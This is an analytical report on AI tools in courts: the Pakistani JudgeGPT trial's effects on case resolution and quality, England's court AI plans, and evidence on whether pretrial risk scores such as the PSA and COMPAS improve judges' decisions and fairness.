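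In about 18% of conversations, judges delegated substantive work to the tool, supplying facts and asking for an outcome, the reasoning or a full opinion. One judge asked whether an accused smuggler was entitled to bail. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker, and judges could reject every answer. But answering a question like the one about bail means giving a recommendation, which is much closer to deciding the case than correcting a judge's grammar is. The logs do not show how often judges followed the advice.

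### Did districts resolve more cases?

Pakistan's yearbooks give the total number of cases resolved in each district per year, but not the number resolved by each judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated the share of each district's judges who took the targeted course in March 2024. They then tested whether the number of resolved cases rose more in 2024 in districts where that share was higher. They adjusted for each district's usual output and for changes common to all districts in a given year.

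The result is 9,239 more cases resolved a year for a district that goes from having no trained judges to having all its judges trained. In the median district, about 20% of judges had taken the course, which corresponds to 1,848 additional cases a year (20% of 9,239). That is 6.3% of the 29,201 cases the average district resolved in a year.

Several checks suggest that the increase was real. Districts with high and low exposure had similar caseloads in 2023, and their output had not been diverging before the trial. When the researchers reshuffled the assignments 1,000 times, the reshuffled assignments rarely produced an estimate as large as the real one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Trained judges did not report longer hours or heavier workloads, so they probably did not just work harder.

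Even with these checks, comparing districts is less reliable than comparing individual judges. The lottery determined which volunteers trained first, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. Districts with many volunteers would tend to have higher exposure, and they may have been improving for other reasons, such as an energetic chief judge. The control group cannot resolve this, because its judges did not start their course until 2025 and the case data end in 2024. The exposure measure also counts 492 judges as untrained, although they received JudgeGPT in September 2024.

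2024 was also an unusual year. Pakistan's trial courts closed 4.96 million cases, up from 3.30 million in 2023, and a tool used by a few hundred judges cannot explain a 50% rise. The calculation removes any increase that all districts shared equally, but not one that happened to be larger in districts with more trained judges. The estimated effect of JudgeGPT is larger for criminal cases than for civil ones, and criminal closures also account for most of the national rise.

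The exposure figures appear to contain an error. A share of judges cannot exceed 1, yet the paper's summary statistics list an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. The median is 0.2, as expected, so the row does not simply list numbers of judges by mistake. If a district with a value of 48 entered the main calculation, the formula would attribute about 443,000 additional cases there to JudgeGPT, 15 times what the average district resolves in a year, and that district alone could largely determine the estimate.

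The paper's evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Two of its alternative calculations are less sensitive to extreme values. One splits districts at the median exposure and also finds a rise in 2024 in the more exposed half. The other uses the logarithm of the number of trained judges, which shrinks the largest values. Its estimate is also positive, but only marginally significant once all the controls are included. Mehmood and colleagues also repeated the main calculation leaving out one region at a time and report that the result stayed positive. However, the plot of that check omits seven regions, including Rawalpindi, that appear in the matching plots for the survey answers.

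An effect this large is also hard to reconcile with how little the judges used the tool. The average district has about 20 judges, so an exposure of 20% means four trained judges. If those four resolved all 1,848 additional cases, each resolved 462 more in a year, an increase of about a third. They sent roughly 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks, so each prompt would have had to lead to about two more resolved cases. This is not impossible, since a judge can reuse a template or apply a clarified rule in many cases, but a smaller effect is more plausible.

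Case counts for each judge would settle much of this, because the researchers could then compare the randomized groups directly.

### Were the additional decisions correct?

A court can resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly, so Mehmood and colleagues looked for signs of carelessness in appeals and the text of opinions.

At the median exposure, appeals fell by an estimated 0.17 or so per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of about 19.4. The fall is not statistically significant at the 5% level with all the controls included, so it does not show that decisions improved. But the result suggests that the tool did not cause a surge of appeals in its first year.

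The appeals in these records go to other judges in the same district courts. Appeals to Pakistan's High Courts can take years, so nobody yet knows whether those courts will reverse more of the decisions. Appeal records also leave out errors that the losing party does not recognize or cannot afford to contest.

The researchers used GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model, to compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. To check the method, two Pakistani lawyers each rated 90 of these pairs. Leaving out ties, the lawyers agreed with each other on the better opinion 73% of the time and with the model 71%.

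This shows that the model rates a legal text about as a lawyer would, which is useful, but the lawyers read only the two opinions. An opinion can be clear and well argued and still misstate what a witness said, and a reader without the case file would not notice. An LLM might also favor prose that another LLM has polished. The judges supplied the opinions, so they may have sent in their better work. The difference is also statistically uncertain, because the study had only 259 judges and one of the paper's tests cannot rule out zero effect.

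Mehmood and colleagues warn in an appendix that giving judges the tool without targeted training may reduce the quality of opinions, but their estimate for that group is positive and very imprecise. They also found no clear change in gender or religious bias in the language of the opinions, though their estimates don't rule out an increase or a decrease.

It would also help to know how the additional cases ended. Before the trial in *Courts of Tomorrow* began, Ash and Mehmood (2024) registered case disposal as a secondary outcome, to be measured if they could get the data. They hoped to track the share of cases dismissed, the number of hearings, the length of cases and how often plaintiffs won. The published results cover only the totals, the split between civil and criminal cases, and appeals. Clearing abandoned lawsuits is useful, but it helps litigants much less than deciding the same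 number of cases after a hearing.

### What would 1,848 more cases do to a backlog?

Even if the estimate is exactly right, a backlog shrinks only if courts resolve more cases than they receive. The average district in the trial had 15,002 cases pending. Suppose it normally receives as many cases as it resolves, 29,201 a year, so its backlog is stable. With JudgeGPT, it would resolve 31,049. The table shows what the backlog would be a year later for different changes in filings.

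| Change in new filings | New cases in the year | Backlog after one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,201 | 13,154 |
| Up 3% | 30,077 | 14,030 |
| Up 6.3% | 31,049 | 15,002 |
| Up 10% | 32,121 | 16,074 |

With no change in filings, the district would need about eight years to clear its backlog. If filings rose by 3% and then stayed at that level, it would need more than 15 years. If they rose by 10%, the backlog would grow even though judges were resolving more cases than ever.

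AI could itself increase the number of cases courts receive, because it makes claims easier to write, including for people without a lawyer. A court might then need AI assistance just to keep its backlog from growing.

Faster research and drafting also help only when a case is waiting for the judge. If it is waiting for a witness, a police report or a lawyer who is busy in another courtroom, writing the judgment in two hours instead of four does not make the hearing happen sooner. The judges in the trial reported spending about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing, a substantial part of their work but far from all of it.

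### Is it worth the money?

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that courts save $38.50 for every dollar they spend on JudgeGPT. Their example is a court with ten judges who each resolve 115 cases a month. If the tool raises that to 153.5, eight judges can resolve the same 1,150 cases. The court saves two salaries, worth $24,646 a year, and pays $624 to give the other eight judges the tool. The net saving of $24,022 is 38.5 times the cost.

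No court saved this money, because Pakistan did not cut any judges, and a court with a large backlog would have no reason to. The calculation also leaves out the labor needed to build the tool, collect the legal documents, maintain the system and help users. When the researchers roughly tripled the cost per user to allow for such overheads, the return fell to $11.80 per dollar.

The ratio depends heavily on the estimate that each trained judge resolves a third more cases. If we again round up to whole judges, a ten-judge court saves no positions unless output per judge rises by at least 11%. If the true gain were 10%, the court would pay for the tool and save nothing on salaries.

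A small gain could still be worthwhile. The tool costs about $78 a year per active user to run, and a judge's salary is about $12,300, so an increase of less than 1% in a judge's output would be worth more than the running costs. The argument for a cheap assistant is therefore much stronger than the argument for the $38.50 figure, provided that the labor costs are spread over many judges and the quality of decisions does not fall.

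The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* suggests that the trial's gains are a minimum, because newer reasoning models write better and hallucinate less than GPT-4, which the trial used. Better models should save judges some checking and rewriting. But if the trial overestimated GPT-4's effect, a newer model could outperform GPT-4 and still produce a gain of less than 6.3%.

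### Gains on single tasks

Experiments on single tasks avoid the problem of district totals, but they do not show whether an institution finishes more cases. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned upper-level law students to do legal tasks with a reasoning model, a retrieval-based legal research tool, or no AI. Both tools raised productivity, measured as work quality relative to time spent, in five of six tasks. The significant gains ranged from 34% to 140%. These gains are far larger than 6.3%, but they apply only to the hours spent on suitable tasks. If such tasks took up a quarter of a lawyer's week and she did them twice as fast, she would save an eighth of her time.

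In a 2025 evaluation of AI tools tested by UK asylum officials, the Home Office estimated that a tool that summarizes interviews saved an average of 23 minutes per case and one that searches country policy saved 37 minutes. However, 9% of the summaries were flawed enough that the Home Office removed them from the pilot. Checking for such flaws takes up some of the time saved, but an official who doesn't check may refuse someone protection because of a bad summary.

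The US Social Security Administration's Insight software searches draft disability decisions for possible errors, such as internal inconsistencies. Minutes saved per draft would be a poor measure of a tool like this, because it could slow down the first decision and still save time overall if fewer cases came back on appeal.

### Plans and current uses in England

The UK government hopes AI will reduce delays in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. On June 9, 2026, it announced AI legal assistants for research and case analysis, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*. Officials describe them as digital paralegals that will summarize documents, look up precedents and manage case files, as Scottish Legal News reported in *England*. Ministers believe the assistants could save thousands of hours of preparation.

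That figure is an untested hope, because the technology had yet to be developed when ministers announced it, as New Law Journal noted in *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026). The Ministry plans to test the assistants in controlled settings before any court uses them. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, has asked for a thorough evaluation of the pilot.

English judges already use AI for smaller jobs, such as anonymizing judgments. Sir Colin Birss, the senior judge quoted earlier, said in April 2026 that the anonymization tool had proved valuable both for removing names and for flagging details that could together identify someone, New Law Journal reported. For instance, a family judgment might mention a parent's unusual job in one paragraph and a small town in another.

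Birss also uploads his finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot and asks it to find inconsistencies. He has clarified some of his wording as a result, though he does not always agree with its suggestions. He told a conference that a clerk could do similar work but the software takes seconds, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). This use is relatively safe because he has already decided the case and knows the text well enough to recognize a bad suggestion.

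His account is credible, but he is one enthusiastic user. Nobody has published a count of how many identifying details the anonymization tool misses, or of how long judges spend on its false alarms. The other English projects have even less evidence behind them:

| Use | Stage in 2026 | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymizing judgments | In use | Judges' comments, reported by New Law Journal |
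| Checking finished judgments | In use by Birss | His own account, reported by Law360 |
| Transcription for asylum tribunal judges | On trial | No figures in the announcement by the Ministry of Justice |
| Finding cases that are ready for trial and grouping similar hearings | Planned | None yet |
| Crown Court assistants | Not yet developed in June | Ministers' forecast |

Some official figures are projections that can be mistaken for results. The Ministry of Justice says that Justice Transcribe, which records and transcribes probation officers' meetings with offenders, could free up the equivalent of 18,750 calendar days a year. That is 450,000 hours if a calendar day means 24 hours, or about 141,000 if it means a working day of seven and a half hours. Either figure would need to allow for the time officers spend correcting transcripts.

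His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS) is exploring AI for transcription, case summaries, search and anonymization (HMCTS, 2026). It promises to expand only the tools that bring clear benefits, according to *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (O'Reilly, 2026). The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also calls for robust testing. These are sensible commitments, but outsiders can judge whether a benefit is clear only if HMCTS publishes its test results, including those for the tools it abandons.

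Officials have also described the limits of these tools differently. The Ministry said in June that AI would play no role in judicial decision-making, according to Scottish Legal News. Four days earlier, O'Reilly wrote that AI may in future assist with some aspects of judicial decision-making, while judges make the final decisions. O'Reilly's version is more realistic, since even summarising the evidence involves selecting what the judge sees.

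The planned tool for scheduling trials could reduce delay without affecting how cases are decided. A courtroom may stand empty when the parties are not ready for trial, and choosing cases that are ready would avoid some of that waste. The benefit would also be easier to measure than the quality of legal research, since courts could count the trials that start on the planned day.

The backlog in the criminal courts was at a record high by October 2026. The government then announced £17.4 million for a pilot of first hearings by video link from police stations and up to £5 million for staff to coordinate cases in every Crown Court, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026). The coordinators will look for problems early and keep individual cases on track, which overlaps with what the AI assistants are supposed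 to do. If the coordinators and the assistants start in the same courts at about the same time and the backlog falls, it will be unclear which of the two helped. The Ministry could find out by introducing the assistants first in randomly chosen courts and comparing how many cases each court completes.

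## Do judges decide better when they see a risk score?

Judges change some of their decisions when they see a risk score, but the best evidence does not show that the decisions improve. In the first randomized trial of a risk assessment tool in a working court, judges made about as many mistakes with the scores as without them. Bail is useful for testing assisted decisions because it is easy to observe whether a defendant comes to court, whereas lawyers can disagree about whether a judgment is correct.

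### Three questions about a risk score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, divide the research into three questions, which are whether the tool predicts what defendants will do, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it. They compare these questions to the stages of testing a drug, which may be safe without working better than the existing treatment. Similarly, a tool can predict well without changing decisions, because judges already know the same facts or ignore the tool.

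Their notation helps show where a judge and a tool differ. Let Y be the outcome, such as whether a defendant misses court. The tool predicts Y from X, the recorded facts, such as age and past convictions. The judge sees X and also U, relevant facts missing from the tool's data, but is influenced by ε, noise that has little or nothing to do with the outcome. The tool's prediction is therefore f(X) and the judge's is g(X, U, ε), where f and g describe how each turns information into a prediction. The judge then makes a decision, D, which may also reflect other aims, such as punishment.

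Suppose a defendant missed a court date last year because he was in the hospital. The missed date is part of X and raises his score, while the hospital stay is part of U and a judge can allow for it. If he also looks sullen because he slept badly in a cell, his expression is part of ε. Ideally, the judge would correct the score for the hospital stay, and seeing the score would keep her from reacting to his expression. But both contribute to her impression of him, and she may not know which of them predicts anything.

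### How well do the tools predict?

Researchers usually measure how well a tool's scores predict an outcome, such as missing court, by the area under the curve (AUC). For every possible cutoff score, the curve plots the share of people with the outcome who score above it against the share of people without the outcome who do. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who came, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

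For example, suppose two defendants who missed court had scores of 4 and 2, and three who came had scores of 3, 2 and 1. That gives six pairs. The tool ranks four of them correctly, ties on one and gets one wrong, so its AUC is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and the commercial tool COMPAS, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. If one defendant goes on to have the outcome a tool predicts, such as missing a court date, and another does not, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 gives the first a higher risk score about 70% of the time. This is clearly better than chance, but it leaves many defendants with misleading scores.

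AUC is more informative than simple accuracy. If only 5% of defendants commit a new crime, a program that predicts "no crime" for everyone is 95% accurate but useless. But AUC measures only how well a program ranks defendants by risk. If a developer doubled every probability, the AUC would stay the same, but a judge would see "40%" for a defendant whose real risk was 20%. Few validation studies report calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual rates.

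A tool may also sort people better in one place than in another. In Bernalillo County, as described earlier, the share of defendants who missed court rose steeply with the PSA score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, defendants with different scores missed court at "surprisingly similar" rates, according to Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, advised that county to limit its use of the scores for missed court dates when deciding which services to offer.

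More complex software might help less than expected. Machine learning gains most from rich data such as images or text, while a risk score typically uses a handful of facts about age and criminal record. Studies that compare machine learning with simpler methods on crime data have had mixed results. Data on reoffending are also uncertain, because researchers usually measure it by arrests or convictions, which depend partly on where the police patrol. Data on missed court dates are more trustworthy.

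### Why it is hard to compare a tool with a judge

Courts learn how defendants behave after release only if judges release them. Suppose a judge jails 300 of 1,000 defendants, and a tool would have recommended releasing 100 of them. Nobody can observe whether those 100 would have come to court. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lender that knows which borrowers repaid but cannot know whether the applicants it rejected would have.

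Researchers can use released defendants with the same scores to estimate how the 100 would have behaved, but only if the judge didn't jail the 100 for good reasons outside the data. If she jailed one man because he had told the police he planned to leave the country, other people with his score are a poor guide to what he would have done.

The other difficulty is that a judge's decision depends on more than a prediction. A judge might release a 19-year-old while fully expecting him to reoffend, because she considers him less to blame than a 40-year-old. A researcher who scored her as a forecaster would count the release as a mistake.

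Laboratory experiments avoid both difficulties by asking people to predict the outcomes of past cases. In one experiment, members of the public did as well as an algorithm. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reproduced this result under similar conditions, but found that algorithms predicted better on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn after each prediction whether they had been right. Judges seldom get such immediate feedback, so the original experiment probably overstated how well people predict. But participants who read a short list of facts have no access to U, which is supposed to be the judge's advantage.

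### The promise: a quarter less crime

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) is the most influential attempt to overcome these problems with real cases. It uses bail decisions in which the law limited judges mainly to considering risk, so other aims should have mattered less. The court assigned cases randomly to judges, some of whom were stricter than others.

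Random assignment reveals some of the missing outcomes. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, the lenient judge's additional releases show how some of the people the strict judge jails would have behaved if released. The researchers tried a range of assumptions about how defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have behaved.

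In their simulations, an algorithm that chose whom to release could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. These are alternative uses of the same improvement, so a court could not have both. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates. The published version, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), reports that the gains included less violent crime and could be achieved while reducing racial disparities.

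Most of the gain came from defendants whose risk the judges had ranked wrongly. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, not just the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people arrested for something minor.

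A second model, trained to imitate the judges' decisions, did better than the judges, probably because it learned their usual responses to the facts and left out their variation from case to case. This suggests that much of that variation was noise.

Rambachan later examined the same cases with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that he estimated at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. This does not mean that 20% of decisions were wrong. Results improved when an algorithm decided only the kinds of cases where judges made systematic errors. Whether it should decide all the cases depended on how heavily one weighed jailing people unnecessarily.

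These results answer the second question, whether a tool can predict better than judges. The model was also more sophisticated than the points tables that courts use. The simulations assumed that courts would always follow its recommendations, but judges who receive a score are free to disagree with it.

### What happened in Dane County

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the first randomized trial of such a tool in a real court. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff in Dane County calculated PSA scores for people attending their first hearing after arrest. The judge received a printout with the scores, the supporting facts and a recommendation only in even-numbered cases.

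The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court without paying anything. In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record. The judge therefore had at least some of U.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 cases from the trial. Their counts allow the following comparison:

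| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that judges in the trial followed the recommendations 70% of the time. This overstates the tool's influence, because judges who never saw the recommendation made the same decision in 69.9% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. It moved some decisions toward cash bail and others away from it, so the overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

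Judges' agreement with a tool does not show whether their decisions were better. A judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime or misses court (a false negative), or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it (a false positive). Researchers can count false negatives but not false positives, because they cannot observe how someone given cash bail would have behaved under a signature bond.

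Random assignment solves part of this problem because the two groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If judges with the tool give signature bonds to more of these people, they must be imposing cash bail on fewer of them. Researchers can therefore measure the change in false positives, though not the total number.

In the counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes, false negatives were 22.4% of cases without the tool and 21.3% with it, a fall of 1.1 percentage points. The share of cases in which someone received a signature bond and committed no new crime rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so false positives fell by about 0.7 points. The combined improvement of less than two points could easily be chance in a trial of this size. With slightly updated data and a more precise method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant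 change in errors for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the court had followed every recommendation. The recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions, calling for cash bail in about 36% of cases when judges imposed it in about 25%, and following them would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. For missed court dates, the judges' decisions were clearly better if one considers an unnecessary cash bail at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who then fails to appear. Below that ratio, the data are not sufficient to tell which is better.

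This comparison partly reflects local policy, since a more lenient table for turning scores into recommendations would have produced fewer unnecessary cash bail decisions. The finding that these recommendations were worse than these judges' decisions therefore doesn't show that judges predict better than algorithms.

Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same facts to Llama 3, one of Meta's LLMs, and told it to decide as a Dane County judge. It too was harsher and less accurate than the judges. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it had only a dozen or so facts about each person, so this result is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the full case file.

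### Why did the scores make no difference?

Griffin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in the trial's final report, which covers the full period. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, the tool reduced the use of signature bonds from 58% to 45%. But 28% of all defendants in the group with the tool were linked to a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without it. The tool had no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness either.

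The report tentatively offers two explanations. The PSA may not have distinguished well between high- and low-risk people in Dane County, and bail itself may have had little effect on behavior. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave with a signature bond but behave with, for example, a low cash bail, while the other 95% would act the same way under either.

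The second explanation makes the lack of effect on crime much less surprising. If the tool changed 6% of decisions, and bail affected the behavior of 5% of the people concerned, the tool would have changed the behavior of about three people in every 1,000. No trial of this size could detect that, so the result does not rule out a benefit where the judge's decision matters more, such as a choice between release and detention.

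It does not explain why accuracy did not improve, however, because accuracy here means whether judges imposed bail on the right people, regardless of whether bail changed those people's behavior. It is more plausible that the score was weak and that judges rarely changed their minds. The same judges also decided cases with and without the printout, so they may have applied what they learned from the tool to cases where they did not have it. This would make its effect look smaller than it was.

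Less rigorous studies are more favorable. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after adopting the PSA and related policies, without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. However, the policy changes may account for most of the improvement.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with lower incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). That ratio would lower an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%, which would be a major reform, though they describe the reduction as small. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason for caution than the size of the effect.

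### When judges have other aims

Virginia's courts began using risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s. If someone convicted of a nonviolent felony scored below a cutoff, the judge received a recommendation not to send them to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cutoff with otherwise very similar people just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

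The scores influenced judges, although fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it. Overall incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not fall, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. If the scores had helped judges identify dangerous people, this change in sentencing should have reduced reoffending, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

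Age partly explains the disappointing results. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the tool, the probability of incarceration for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

Whether these judges were wrong depends on the purpose of a sentence. If it is only to prevent crime, their leniency toward young people was a mistake. If a sentence should also reflect blame, they may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that it did not justify imprisoning a 20-year-old. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that if judges had strictly followed the risk scores, incarceration would have fallen but sentences for young people would have increased,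 a trade-off that a legislature could reasonably accept or reject.

This also casts doubt on the size of the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated. Their judges were supposed to consider mainly risk, but Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges are reluctant to jail teenagers even when the law requires them to consider only prevention. If so, some apparent prediction errors could be mercy. Mercy is a less convincing explanation for why judges released people with a 75% risk about as often as people with a 48% risk, unless the riskier group was much younger.

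### Which overrides improve decisions?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The usual reason for leaving the final decision to a judge is that she can override the tool when she knows something it does not. For most judges in the study, however, overrides brought back human mistakes instead of adding useful information.

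The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and reacted less to dramatic events. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, they were, for instance, less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. In the notation above, the better judges relied more on U and less on ε than the others did. The study covered only 62 judges, so 10% is about six people.

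These findings seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where judges outperformed the recommendations. The difference may be partly because Dane County's recommendations were harsh, so judges could do better just by being more lenient. The Dane County data also give little reason to trust overrides in general, since Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges did not necessarily override the tool in the right cases.

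A court that adopts a risk tool should therefore find out which judges' overrides help. It could record the reason for each override and later compare the outcomes. This would be slow because a single judge may override the tool too rarely for a reliable estimate, and the court would still lack outcomes for people in jail. But abolishing overrides would remove the good ones too, and judges could no longer correct a score based on someone else's criminal record.

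Judges may also follow a tool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. Better predictions therefore cannot explain the added influence.

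Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability, because the judge can point to the tool if a released defendant commits a crime. Evidence from Virginia offers some support. The state's tool for sex offenders could only raise recommended sentences, yet sentences fell on average after it was introduced, perhaps because a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient.

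Elections appear to make judges more willing to follow recommendations to detain. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to do so for high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

### The COMPAS dispute

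In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both claims can be true.

In a hypothetical example, 40% of the 1,000 people in group A and 20% of the 1,000 people in group B reoffend. A tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group as high-risk, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

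| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 240 | 120 |
| All people flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 160 | 80 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 600 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 26.7% | 10% |

The false positive rate, the share of harmless people whom the tool flags, is 27% in group A (160 of 600) and 10% in group B (80 of 800). A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, as Northpointe would want, but a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged, which was ProPublica's complaint.

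The gap follows from the different rates of reoffending. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and t the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. Then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If v and t are equal in both groups, the false positive rates can be equal only if p is also equal or the tool produces no false positives. This constraint also applies to a better but still imperfect tool. Suppose its developers reduced group A's false positive rate to 10% while it still flagged the same 240 reoffenders. It would then flag 60 people who would not reoffend, and a flag would indicate an 80% chance of reoffending in group A, compared with 60% in group B.

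The arithmetic also applies to judges, because it covers any method of sorting people into two categories. A judge who worked from intuition instead of COMPAS would face the same conflict, and the judge's error rates would be harder to measure.

A court therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters most. A judge who reads a score has good reason to want it to mean the same thing for everyone. But a harmless person in group A cares about the risk of being jailed needlessly, and has little reason to be satisfied with flags that are equally reliable for both groups. The case for reducing that person's risk is stronger when people lose their jobs or homes because they are detained than when a flag leads only to an extra text message about the court date.

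The example also assumes that the reoffending rates are accurate. If police arrest people in group A more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 40% and 20% comes from policing. A flag could then predict rearrest equally well in both groups while exaggerating the danger posed by group A. Switching to another fairness formula would not correct this, because all of them use the same flawed records.

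How judges respond to the scores matters too. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that Virginia's tool increased racial disparities statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths. Disparities did grow in the courts where the tool had the most influence, partly because judges there gave Black defendants harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score. A systematic review summarized by Policy Research Associates is more reassuring. Most of the evidence shows no harsher treatment of minority defendants, and more than a third of the articles found that the tools reduced existing disparities. The review covers many tools and courts, so its overall findings may not hold for a particular one. In the Loomis case, which a later section discusses, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing.

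### What applies to language models?

The lesson about agreement also applies to LLM assistants. If judges accept 90% of an assistant's draft orders, that could mean they trust it too much, or that they would have decided 85% of those cases the same way without it. Researchers need a comparison group to tell which explanation is right. The Pakistani trial described earlier had one, but it measured the number and style of decisions much better than their correctness.

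With LLMs too, it may matter whether people see the advice before or after judging the case themselves. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments on judgments in a legal context. When the AI's assessment was wrong, participants who judged the case before seeing the assessment came closer to what the testimonies indicated. When the assessment was correct, seeing it first seemed to help in the first experiment, but the effect was not significant in the larger second one. A court could ask judges to record a provisional view before they open a draft, though this would take up some of the time the draft would have saved.

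Courts might also show advice less often. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 online participants to estimate the risk that defendants would violate the terms of their release. One group always saw an algorithm's estimate after making their own. Another saw it only when a second program predicted that it would help. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the group that saw it selectively scored 0.781, compared with 0.770 for the group that always saw it and 0.719 for people who had no advice.

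This gain was small. Participants who received selective advice wrongly classed fewer harmless defendants as risky (23% against 38%) but missed more of the actual violators (51% against 42%). A similar approach might work for legal drafting if an assistant could identify when its advice was likely to improve on the judge's own view. Nobody has shown that this works with judges and LLMs.

The conflict over aims in Virginia could also recur with LLMs, because a judge who disagrees with the priorities behind an LLM's recommendation may ignore it. The effect on liability that Albright suggests could recur too, because a judge who wants to be lenient may welcome the recommendation as cover. The COMPAS arithmetic will apply whenever an LLM sorts people into categories such as "likely to pay" and "unlikely to pay".

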